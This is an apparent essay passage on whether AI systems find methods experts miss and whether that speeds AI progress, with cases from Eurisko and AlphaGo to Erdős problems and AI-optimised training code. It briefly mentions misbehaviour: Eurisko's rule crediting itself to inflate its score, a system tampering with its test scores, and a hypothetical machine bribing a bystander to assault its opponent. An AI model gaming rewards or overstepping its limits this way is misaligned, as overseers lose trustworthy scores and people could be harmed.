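Being unable to recognise a solution still makes a forecaster's position a good deal worse than merely failing to think of it. Suppose a machine prints a thousand proposals for improving an AI system, and ten of them would work. If experts can recognise the good ones, they can read the proposals and keep those ten. If the good ones depend on facts the experts lack, they look like the other 990, and someone has to test all thousand. A forecaster who merely failed to think of a method can ask more people or brainstorm for longer. With a method like the air conditioner, somebody may well suggest it, but the panel will reject it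 because they can't see that it would work.

A smarter mind might also find a solution that people could not understand even after seeing it work, as a chimpanzee might watch an air conditioner all day and learn nothing. An optimist may reply that human brains and computers are both general-purpose, so a person with enough paper could follow anything a machine can do. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, answers this well. It argues that an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years could perhaps work through human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, and no such ant will ever exist.

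A system that is worse than people can also surprise them. Arbital allows for an AI that is less competent overall but searches a part of the problem that people find hard to search, and most anecdotes about surprising algorithms can be read this way. The program that beat KataGo with a ring of stones lost to a novice. *Rich domain*, another entry from the same collection, describes an older case in which an evolutionary program, which varies designs at random and keeps the ones that score best, had to wire transistors into a circuit that keeps time. Though the program was not clever, it built a radio that picked up a regular signal from nearby equipment. An unexpected solution is therefore weak evidence that its finder is smarter than people, and it doesn't show that the finder will produce more.

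### Why people might fail to recognise a solution

One argument for strong uncontainability is that most practical problems are rich. *Rich domain* defines a problem as rich for us if it has too many irregular possibilities for us to find all the best strategies by searching, and its known rules don't let us easily prove that some outcome is out of reach. Abstract tic-tac-toe is at the poor end of the scale, chess and Go as pure games are richer, and the real world is at the rich end.

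A game moves along the scale when people actually play it, because they can win in ways that aren't in the rule book. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some for chess, such as annoying the opponent, bribing him with candy, drugging him or moving a piece when he looks away. It then proposes that people put the chance of uncontainability at one in three or higher for any superintelligence with more options than a machine that only reports whether mathematical statements have proofs. That is a modest figure for such a sweeping claim, and it concerns the milder kind of uncontainability, where an agent finds options people overlooked.

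The chess list is persuasive about security but less relevant to the speed of AI progress, because most of its entries are ways to be credited with a win. Similarly, a system that tampers with its own test scores has found an option its designers overlooked, but it is no more capable than before. The rich setting also contains real shortcuts to better AI, but a list of ways to cheat doesn't show how many.

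The other argument is historical, and Yudkowsky made it with his example of the Victorians. Past generations were wrong about what was possible, so it would be odd if ours were the first to be right.

It would not be reasonable to dismiss this, but the history has a particular shape. 

Ways of cooling a house changed little between the tenth century and the eleventh. Most of the surprises came after about 1700, once people had thermometers, vacuum pumps and batteries to experiment with. People in the twentieth century knew facts that nobody in the tenth could have reached by thinking alone. So the precedent supports strong uncontainability only for a system that has learned things people don't know. That could happen fairly quickly in AI design, because most of its experiments run on computers.

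People who doubt strong uncontainability point to domains that science understands well. Chemists know enough about reactions and the underlying physics to be confident that no mind, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Yudkowsky used lead and gold for the opposite purpose, as an example of something people once thought impossible and later did. Both uses are right, because physicists turn lead into gold by knocking pieces off the nucleus in a particle accelerator, which is not a chemical reaction. A chemist in 1900 would have been right to rule out doing it with a chemical reaction but wrong to rule it out altogether.

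The doubters' other argument is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody from another star has turned up. Yudkowsky himself counted it in 2013 as evidence against faster-than-light travel, and it is real evidence, but weak. Suppose a forecaster gives such travel a 10% chance of being possible. She thinks that having no visitors is 50% likely if it is possible, since life may be rare, and 90% likely if it is not. The lack of visitors should then lower her 10% to about 6%. The argument also applies only to powers that would be visible from other stars, so it gives no evidence against, for example, a way to train AI systems with a hundredth of the computing power.

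### Problems with no room left

A problem is closed, as opposed to rich, when people already know the best solution or can prove that nothing much better exists. Tic-tac-toe is closed because anyone who learns the basic strategy can force a draw, even against a superintelligence. Arbital adds the loophole that a machine might turn some of its transistors into a radio, reach the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player, though this would not be a win at tic-tac-toe itself.

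Large problems can also leave a smart mind little room to do better. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* ties a domain's richness to whether extra computing power brings any improvement on the best solution so far. It contrasts this with a landscape that is flat except for one peak that no feasible search would reach. A twelve-digit combination lock is like this, because a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was. A genius who tries one combination a second will need about 16,000 years on average, the same as anyone else guessing at that speed. Intelligence helps only by finding a way to open the lock without guessing the combination.

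Sorting shows how precise a limit can be. Suppose someone has to put a million items in order and can only pick two at a time and ask which comes first. Each question has two possible answers, so two questions can distinguish at most four cases, and n questions at most 2ⁿ. Three items can be in six possible orders, so two questions are not always enough. A million items can be in 1,000,000! orders, a number with more than five and a half million digits, and 2ⁿ reaches it only when n is about 18.49 million. Any method that works by comparing pairs will therefore sometimes need at least that many comparisons.

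Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, sorts each half of a list separately and then merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their front items. It never needs more than about 18.95 million comparisons to sort a million items. Any method that sorts by comparing items needs at least about 18.49 million in the worst case, so no mind using such a method can improve on merge sort's worst case by more than about 460,000 comparisons, or 2.4%. People can know this without knowing anything about the mind.

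Radix sort can put a million six-digit numbers in order without comparing any two of them. If each number is on a card, a clerk can deal the cards into ten piles by their last digit, gather the piles in order, deal them again by the fifth digit, and so on. After six rounds the whole list is in order, and she has placed six million cards. Placing a card and comparing a pair take different amounts of work, so this figure is not directly comparable with a count of comparisons, but computers often sort numbers faster this way. The proof that sorting requires a minimum number of comparisons still holds, but it applies only to methods that rely on comparisons alone. Radix sort has its own limit, since the clerk must look at every number at least once.

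Some problems become so much harder as they grow that a computer a million times faster can handle only slightly larger ones. If each extra item doubles the work, the faster machine can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. Critics have inferred that a superintelligence would be little better than people at such problems. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that the theorems behind this argument usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a famously hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

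That example also supports the critics. If the known tour is within 0.0474% of the best, a superintelligence could shorten it by no more than that. Gwern shows that hard problems can often be approximated well, but where people already have a good approximation, a smarter mind can gain little except speed.

One of the critics Gwern answers, the writer Ramez Naam, tried to apply this reasoning to AI design. He argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only an AI 70% as intelligent as itself. The arithmetic seems to be that twice the ability can handle a problem 1.4 times as large, and 1.4 is 70% of 2. But the team, with an intelligence of 1, has already built an AI with an intelligence of 2. That AI could build one of about 2.8, which could build one of 3.4, then 3.7, and the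 series settles at 4. Naam is still right that there is no runaway under his assumption, though each AI is more intelligent than the last. Gwern objects that Naam also held computing resources fixed, which a capable system would try to change. The larger weakness is that Naam's squared difficulty is a guess borrowed from chemical simulation, and nobody has proved anything similar about designing minds.

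### Limits from physics

Some limits rest on assumptions that nobody expects to escape. The second law of thermodynamics rules out a machine that runs forever on its own output, even for a superintelligence. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* raises the idea that recursive self-improvement is a perpetual motion machine, and asks whether anyone has a similar proof against it. Nobody seems to have one. Unlike a perpetual motion machine, an AI project constantly takes in electricity, chips and data. Evolution also produced human brains from ape brains without breaking any law of physics.

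Heat doesn't flow by itself from a cool room to a hot street, so a scholar who knew only that much could have rejected the air conditioner on principle. The second law of thermodynamics allows the machine as long as something supplies work, but it limits how much heat that work can move. With the room at 25°C and the street at 35°C, one unit of electricity can move at most about 30 units of heat. Home units move three or four. A superintelligence that cooled the room by pumping heat outside could therefore improve on them by a factor of at most perhaps eight or ten, though it could also insulate the walls so that less heat had to be pumped.

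Computing has a similar limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out. Erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, so at room temperature a joule of energy allows at most about 3×10²⁰ erasures. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* assumes ten erasures for each low-precision calculation, which gives 3×10¹⁹ calculations per joule. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 3×10¹², roughly ten million times fewer. Much of that gap may be impractical to close. Forethought also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that the present way of making chips could improve about 200-fold. A computer that never erased anything could in principle go below Landauer's limit, though nobody has built a useful one.

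### Chaos and the pinball table

Another kind of limit is that some problems are too hard for any mind. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that such problems are more common than people assume when they imagine what a superintelligence could do. Both wrote for AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI. They rely mainly on chaos theory, which deals with systems where a tiny uncertainty grows exponentially. The usual example is weather. Simulations of the atmosphere are good for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than the local historical averages.

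Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, imagines a frictionless table with three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres from the others, and a ball that the player tries to keep bouncing between them. If the ball hits a disk slightly to one side of the expected point, it meets the curve at a slightly different angle. The bounce doubles the difference in angle, and the actual and expected paths spread apart on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2 × 5 / 2, or 5. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows 244 million-fold in twelve bounces, to 2.4 centimetres, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

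Measuring the ball's position a million times more precisely extends the prediction by only eight or nine bounces, and quantum mechanics prevents anyone from measuring it much more precisely than the width of an atom. So Heninger concludes that no intelligence can predict this game more than twelve bounces ahead.

The calculation holds up, but Heninger also concludes that chaos limits how well anyone can play. Readers objected at once, and his own essay contains most of the objection. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and brings it back. They avoid the disks, so they don't need to predict what happens there, and the limit on prediction doesn't stop them from scoring for a very long time.

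The twelve-bounce limit applies to a player who doesn't intervene after launching the ball. Gwern's essay quotes a paraphrase of von Neumann, who is supposed to have said that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Suppose a camera and an electromagnet could correct the ball's path after every second bounce, to within a tenth of a millimetre. The error would grow 25-fold between corrections, to 2.5 millimetres, and the ball would stay on course as long as the corrections continued.

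*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that if chaos is common and planning needs prediction, people should be unable to plan either, yet they plainly can. To conclude from chaos that a superintelligence would be weak, one must also assume that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. The paper argues that there is no good reason to assume this. That seems right, though there is equally little reason to assume that the remaining regularities are large.

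*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), another AI Impacts page from the same investigation, more cautiously claims that chaos reduces the benefit of each extra unit of intelligence, and that how steeply benefits rise with intelligence should affect how fast a takeoff one expects. It discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who noted that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They took this as a sign that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer horizons. AI Impacts answers that charm or some other talent may matter more in those jobs, which would produce the same figures, and doubts their conclusion that people with narrow AI tools could keep up with a superintelligence.

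Chaos probably matters little for AI design. Two training runs that start from different random numbers end with different internal values, but they usually reach similar scores, and a designer needs to predict the score. She can also stop a run that goes badly and start another. Chaos matters more for an AI that must predict particular events months ahead, such as a market's movements or a single person's actions.

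### How much room AI design has

Nobody has a bound for AI design like the one for sorting. The human brain is the best evidence that current methods are far from the best possible, because it learns to do nearly everything people do on about 20 watts. *10 quick takes about AGI* proposes using the brain as a yardstick by listing the tasks that AI systems do about as well as people and working out what share of the brain's neurons and energy goes into them.

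Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, so comparing brains with AI training can't show which uses more. The estimates that AI Impacts collects run from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations a second. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took roughly 2×10²⁵ operations to train, by the usual outside estimate. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, a twenty-year-old has used about 6×10²³, or about a thirtieth of GPT-4's total, and current methods look inefficient. If it does 10¹⁸, the low end of what most experts said in one informal poll, she has used about thirty times more than GPT-4, and current methods look efficient.

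The difference in how much text people and models learn from is more telling. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by the age of twenty, roughly a fifty-thousandth as much text. People also learn from sight and touch, have brains shaped by evolution, and know far fewer subjects than the models do. Even so, these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, which suggests that much better ways of learning from text exist. The gap doesn't show that anyone could find them soon, or that they would run efficiently on chips.

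Some AI abilities require a minimum amount of storage and data that no method can reduce. A model that can recite a million random seven-digit telephone numbers has to store about 23 bits for each, or nearly three megabytes in all, and it has to be shown the numbers first, because no algorithm can deduce them. Better methods therefore have less room to improve AI's knowledge of arbitrary facts than its reasoning from them, and nobody knows how much of what AI does depends on each.

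The strongest evidence against large room for improvement would be a proof that learning a given skill takes at least a certain amount of data or computing, if current systems came close to that minimum and the proof's assumptions were hard to avoid. It would also count as evidence if laboratories with different approaches all arrived at the same efficiency and stayed there while they hired more researchers. Some families of algorithms have improved enormously over the decades and others hardly at all, so it would not be surprising in itself to find either a lot of room or very little.

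However, a standstill would be weaker evidence than a proof. Researchers who stop making progress may have found the best method, or they may have to work through changes that bring no gain before they reach a better one, and they can't tell which. If the better method depends on facts they don't have, they may already have seen and rejected the design that leads to it. In AI design, this mistake is at least easy to correct where a small trial run would show the gain, because researchers can see that a design works without knowing why.

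## Methods AI systems found that experts had missed

AI systems have been finding methods that experts missed since at least 1981, when a computer program designed the winning fleet for a war game. Such cases are the most direct evidence for the claims that a smarter system searches better, that much better methods exist, and that people can't list them in advance. The significance of each case depends on whether experts had really missed the method, whether they accepted it once they saw it, and how much it helped anyone build better AI. Whether experts accept a method on sight separates the milder kind of cognitive uncontainability from the strong kind. Its usefulness for building AI matters separately, because a method can surprise everyone without making AI improve any faster.

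### Eurisko's fleets

In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to enter a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design fleets of warships under a long set of rules and a fixed budget, then fight each other. Neither Lenat nor Eurisko had ever played against a person. Eurisko applied rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases", simulated battles and varied the designs that won. It could also vary its rules of thumb, and it moved on from extreme cases to cases close to the extremes.

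Most entrants built fast ships with large guns. Lenat brought dozens of slow, heavily armoured ships covered in small weapons, and won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to reward manoeuvrable fleets. Lenat's new fleet destroyed its own damaged ships so that they wouldn't slow the rest, and he won again. The organisers then told him they would stop holding the tournament if he came back, and he stayed away.

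Experienced players had missed a better strategy, and they accepted it once it beat them. But Eurisko was not smarter than the players. It could fight far more practice battles, and Lenat reviewed its results and threw out the bad ideas. In a 1983 paper, he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone.

Eurisko also applied its discoveries to itself, as the argument about AI progress requires, but it could not keep improving. One of its new rules earned a very high score by finding successful ideas and adding its own name to the list of their creators. Lenat concluded that the program lacked knowledge of the world, and he spent the following decades on Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that Eurisko lacked insight and was mostly varying its rules blindly.

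### Move 37 and the players who came after

AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. On its 37th move in the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, next to one of Lee's. Players had long thought that pressing down from so high gave the opponent too much territory along the side. Professionals commenting on the game didn't know whether the move was brilliant or a mistake. AlphaGo's network, which had first learned from human games, estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play it. AlphaGo won that game and took the match 4–1.

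Every professional knew the move was legal but had learned to reject it. The same was true of an early invasion of the corner. Teachers used to warn students against it, but professionals now play it routinely because the programs do.

Lee's one win, in the fourth game, came from move 78. AlphaGo had also given that move about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and it responded poorly. So the weaker player also found something the stronger one had missed.

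Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a strong Go program to compare more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 with the moves the program would have chosen. By this measure, the quality of play changed little for more than six decades and then rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were more often good ones than before. Because a Go program scored the moves, the measure favours players who copy such programs, though these programs also beat all human players.

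Players in 2015 were not near the limit of the game, even though thousands of them, playing full-time with money and reputation at stake, had gone decades without improving by this measure. An observer at the time could easily have mistaken that plateau for the limit, so a plateau alone is weak evidence that experts have little left to learn.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) made a more deliberate attempt to extract knowledge from a program. They studied AlphaZero, also from Google DeepMind, which was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. They looked inside its network for numerical patterns that separated the lines it chose from the lines it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the network could learn from it and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Then they gave four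 top grandmasters positions that illustrated each pattern, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them on new positions of the same kind.

All four grandmasters improved. With so few players and positions, the size of the improvement means little, and some of it may have come from practice. Still, they could understand and learn from ideas that human chess had apparently not developed. Neither the chess patterns nor move 37 helped anyone design a better AI system. The training methods behind both programs were useful to AI research, but people invented those methods.

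### Erdős problem 1196

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems. Number 1196 in the mathematician Thomas Bloom's catalogue of them concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as the primes or the numbers from 51 to 100. To measure such a set, mathematicians add up 1/(a log a) for every member a. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured in 1966 that if all the members are very large, the total can't be much more than 1. Jared Lichtman, who has worked on primitive sets for years, had lowered the proven limit to about 1.399.

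OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro lowered the bound in an Erdős problem on primitive sets to 1. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* that the model took about 80 minutes to find the solution and another 30 to write it up. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, including Lichtman and Terence Tao, turned the idea into a general method in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026).

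The method takes a random walk from a number down through its divisors to 1. At each step, it divides by a divisor chosen at random, using weights from the von Mangoldt function, which gives every power of a prime p the weight log p and every other number zero. For any whole number above 1, the weights of its divisors add up to its logarithm, so dividing them by that logarithm gives probabilities. The divisors of 12 with nonzero weight are 2, 3 and 4, with weights log 2, log 3 and log 2. From 12, the walk therefore has a 28% chance of dividing by 2 and landing on 6, a 44% chance of dividing by 3 and landing on 4, and a 28% chance of dividing by 4 and landing on 3.

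Each number on the walk divides all the numbers before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. The probabilities that the walk hits each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. The conjecture then follows from choosing the starting points so that the walk passes through each large number a with probability close to 1/(a log a).

Earlier proofs in effect used a non-random walk that always removed the largest prime factor, so that 12 went to 4, then 2, then 1. Alexeev and colleagues point out that the version of the conjecture suited to that walk is false by a factor of about 1.78. This helps explain why people who followed the established approach, which dates to a 1935 paper by Erdős, could not prove the conjecture.

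The experts who missed this method included people who badly wanted the answer. Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that players had ignored out of taste and convention. Kevin Barreto wrote that human mathematicians had overlooked the model's step. He was about to join OpenAI, but the other enthusiasts had no such tie. Every part of the proof had long been familiar, but nobody had combined them in this way.

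They also accepted it almost at once. Using the same walks, the group proved a second conjecture from 1966, found a shorter proof of a theorem that had taken Lichtman years, and settled a corrected form of another conjecture that specialists regarded as central to the area. GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proofs of both 1966 conjectures without human help, but people supplied the main ideas for the shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem, and the human authors wrote and checked the final versions of everything. The method didn't recover the best known constant in one older theorem, and the group couldn't extend it to a related problem about sets of real numbers, which lack the same structure of divisors.

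Problem 1196 is good evidence that one unforeseen method can lead to several results. No one has reported that the method helped with AI design.

### Counting the failures

People know about problem 1196 because the attempt succeeded. They hear much less about failed attempts, which limits how much any one success can prove.

When the first AI solutions to Erdős problems appeared in January 2026, Tao warned that the problems differ enormously in difficulty and that one left open for fifty years may be one that nobody seriously tried, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. He also warned that AI systems had several times "solved" problems whose solutions were already in print. Around the same time, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts, including failed ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*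 (2026) gives the success rate as one to two percent, with most successes on the easier problems.

Selection can also affect which fields get attention. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes Erdős problems as the area where AI has had its greatest mathematical successes and discusses what makes them unusual. Progress on them may not carry over to the rest of mathematics, and is even less likely to carry over to AI research.

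Epoch AI designed a test to deal with most of these problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult, provided that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI system got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no human help (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so an invalid proof would be rejected. Failures can't be left out of the count because each system attempts every conjecture.

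GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved 2 of the 68. Four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, which raised the total to 5. Most of the other 63 conjectures also got repeated attempts, 172 in all, and none succeeded. Including the failures, the computing cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution.

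One of the extra three disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931, when he was 18. The conjecture concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is 7 instead of 8. Erdős thought that for a set of n numbers, the largest member could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction people had found brought the fraction down to about 0.22, and Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes.

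Bloom is cautious about how new these solutions are. He and Adamczewski write that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to known techniques that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell whether a proof contains a significant new idea. Astra solved one of the problems in all six of its attempts, and on a first look the six solutions contain three different arguments. This suggests that there were several ways to solve the problem, and that when people have missed one solution, they may well have missed others.

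The test may also understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean is hard in itself. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another famous Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages, but according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to build up a deep theorem from scratch. Human researchers adapted the proof's main technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026).

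The score of 2 out of 68 was out of date within weeks. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced that agents running an unreleased model had solved at least 372 long-standing problems. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI had posed about 4,000, a success rate of about 9%. A solution took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by a public model. Only 127 of the solved problems came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI has not released data on the problems its agents failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of Bloom's 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in this release, so a quarter of a list chosen for difficulty was solved in about two months.

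OpenAI's August announcement had provided even less information. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented the results as a selection, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not disclosed how many.

Unreported failures don't weaken the evidence that experts had missed better methods, since a single correct proof is enough to show that. But they make the published successes poor evidence of how often a search will succeed, which a forecaster also needs to know to estimate how fast AI could improve. If 372 successes had come from 372 attempts, one could point the system at any problem and expect an answer. If they had come from 4,000 attempts, only about one in eleven would have worked, and OpenAI has published nothing that would tell an outsider which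 ones. Even at that rate, a system can find hundreds of unforeseen methods if attempts are cheap to run and a machine can check the results.

### A proof that experts accepted before they understood it

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is a Lean program of 17 million lines. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that maintains its mathematical library certified the proof after running it through several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also verified it on his own computer, according to Eisenstadt and Metz's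 *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*.

The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis builds on work from 1969, when Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he found a chain of transformations that could replace the calculus, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he is not yet an expert in the parts it supplied.

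Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the Riemann hypothesis, told reporters that he had not expected the result and doubted that any human was about to find it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. He had not read a manuscript when he said this, and he expected simpler proofs to turn up.

No earlier case comes as close to strong uncontainability. Without a checker, a specialist could hardly have recognised the 17 million lines as a proof. James Maynard, a Fields medallist, said that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Yet mathematicians accepted it in about a day because they trust the checker, much as the eleventh-century householder would trust an air conditioner once it was running. People may still come to understand the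 proof, in which case only its length and the speed at which it was produced will have been beyond them.

Hindustan Times reported in October that 28 Fields medallists had warned in an open letter that AI companies' use of open problems to test their models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. If they are right, some of these solutions will settle a question without leading to further work, unlike the method from problem 1196.

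djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, compares the mathematicians' situation with that of Go players after AlphaGo but points out an important difference. People can go on competing at Go however strong the programs get, whereas mathematics accumulates, and a theorem stays proved. For the argument about AI progress, accumulation is the part that counts, because methods can only speed up research if later work builds on them.

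### Methods for building AI

Matrix multiplication is the most obvious place where new mathematics could improve AI, because training and running a model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. The ordinary method needs 64 multiplications for two four-by-four tables. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs 49. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in May 2025, found one that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement for that case since Strassen's.

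AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a computer program, scores every version automatically, and builds on the versions that score best. It therefore works only where a computer can do the scoring. Its designers tested it on more than 50 open mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

AlphaEvolve also shortened the training of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, by about 1%. This saving is often mentioned along with the 48 multiplications, but it came from a different discovery, a better way to cut a large matrix multiplication into pieces that suit the chip. The new method made one important piece of code 23% faster, and that code takes up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered about 0.7% of the computing capacity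 in Google's data centres. Skilled engineers had missed these methods, but they could read and check the resulting code, and Google put it to use. These are the clearest cases so far in which an unforeseen method made AI cheaper to build, and the gains were small.

OpenAI's October release contains a far more dramatic result on the same subject. The work needed to multiply two n-by-n tables grows as n³ by the ordinary method, and the best published exponent had been about 2.37. The blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) lists a reduction to 2.25. For tables 10,000 wide, an exponent of 2.25 instead of 3 would mean a thousand times fewer multiplications, ignoring the fixed multiplier that the exponent leaves out. That multiplier is usually enormous in methods of this kind, and nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. If someone does, the gain will be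 much larger than AlphaEvolve's. For now, the result shows that a method can greatly surprise mathematicians without making chips any faster.

Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) reports larger gains. The company gives its models a program that trains a small language model and asks them to make the program run as fast as possible. Over roughly a year, its best model's average speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

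This is good evidence that AI systems are getting better at searching for improvements and now search far faster than people. It is weaker evidence that they find methods experts hadn't foreseen, because programmers know many ways to make code faster, and combining a lot of them well could account for the whole 52-fold gain. The comparison also doesn't show what a skilled person would reach in a month.

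Anthropic's own measure of the overall effect is much smaller. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, reported no sustained doubling of the pace of AI development that the company could attribute to AI, although Anthropic is well placed to see such a change in its own research. The two findings are compatible. If speeding up code accounts for a tenth of the work of developing a model, doing that tenth 52 times faster makes the whole job only about 11% faster, assuming nothing else changes. The effect could still be substantial, since a pace 50% higher would also fall short of a doubling.

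The answers to the three questions for each case are as follows.

| Case | Had experts missed it? | Did they accept it once shown? | What it added to building better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko's fleets, 1981–82 | Yes, though Lenat did much of the work | Yes, after losing to it | Almost nothing; its changes to its own rules petered out |
| AlphaGo's move 37, 2016 | Yes; they knew the option and thought it poor | Yes, and professional play improved afterwards | Nothing directly |
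| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Apparently | Yes; four grandmasters learned from them | Nothing directly |
| Erdős problem 1196, 2026 | Yes, since 1935 | Yes, and experts extended the method | Nothing reported |
| FrontierMath Erdős, 2026 | Yes, for the 5 of 68 that GPT-6 Astra solved over all attempts | Yes, by computer check; experts are still studying the ideas | Nothing reported |
| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Probably | Yes, by computer check, before anyone fully understood it | Nothing reported |
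| AlphaEvolve's matrix-splitting method, 2025 | Yes | Yes; Google uses it | About 1% off Gemini's training time |
| Anthropic's training-code task, 2026 | Unclear; known techniques may explain it | Yes; the score is a measured running time | About 52 times on one task, with no sustained doubling of the overall pace |

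## Whether forecasts that omit unforeseen methods come out too low

AI systems have found good methods that experts had missed, so a forecast that adds up the improvements people can name will probably leave some out. The fourth premise is that such a forecast therefore comes out too low.

### A correction that works once

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to speed up AI research fourfold, but thinks that by next year she is equally likely to expect a fourfold or an eightfold speedup, depending on what she learns in the meantime. Her forecast today should already be sixfold, the average of the two, because if she can predict which way her forecast will move, she has a reason to move it now.

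So the expected error of a good forecast is zero, where an error is positive if the result is above the forecast and negative if it is below. The forecaster may still expect to be wrong. Someone who forecasts the total of two dice as 7 will be wrong five times out of six, but she has no reason to forecast 8 instead.

A forecaster can therefore follow Yudkowsky's advice to expect surprises without changing her estimate. She should raise it only if she thinks most of the surprises will push the outcome higher. Yudkowsky gave a reason to think so in 2013, when he complained that Hanson's estimates were predictably too low. Anyone who accepts the complaint should correct for it, but it then no longer applies to the new estimate. A critic who answers "more than that" to every figure is claiming that even the corrected forecast is predictably too low, and he needs new evidence each time.

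Here is an invented example of a forecast that already includes unforeseen methods. The last column shows how long AI research would take to make what used to be a year's progress.

| What happens | Chance | Speed-up of AI research | Time for a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known methods work as expected | 70% | 4x | 3 months |
| Someone or something finds an unforeseen method | 15% | 40x | 9 days |
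| An unforeseen obstacle cancels the gains | 15% | 1x | 12 months |
| Average | | about 9x | about 4 months |

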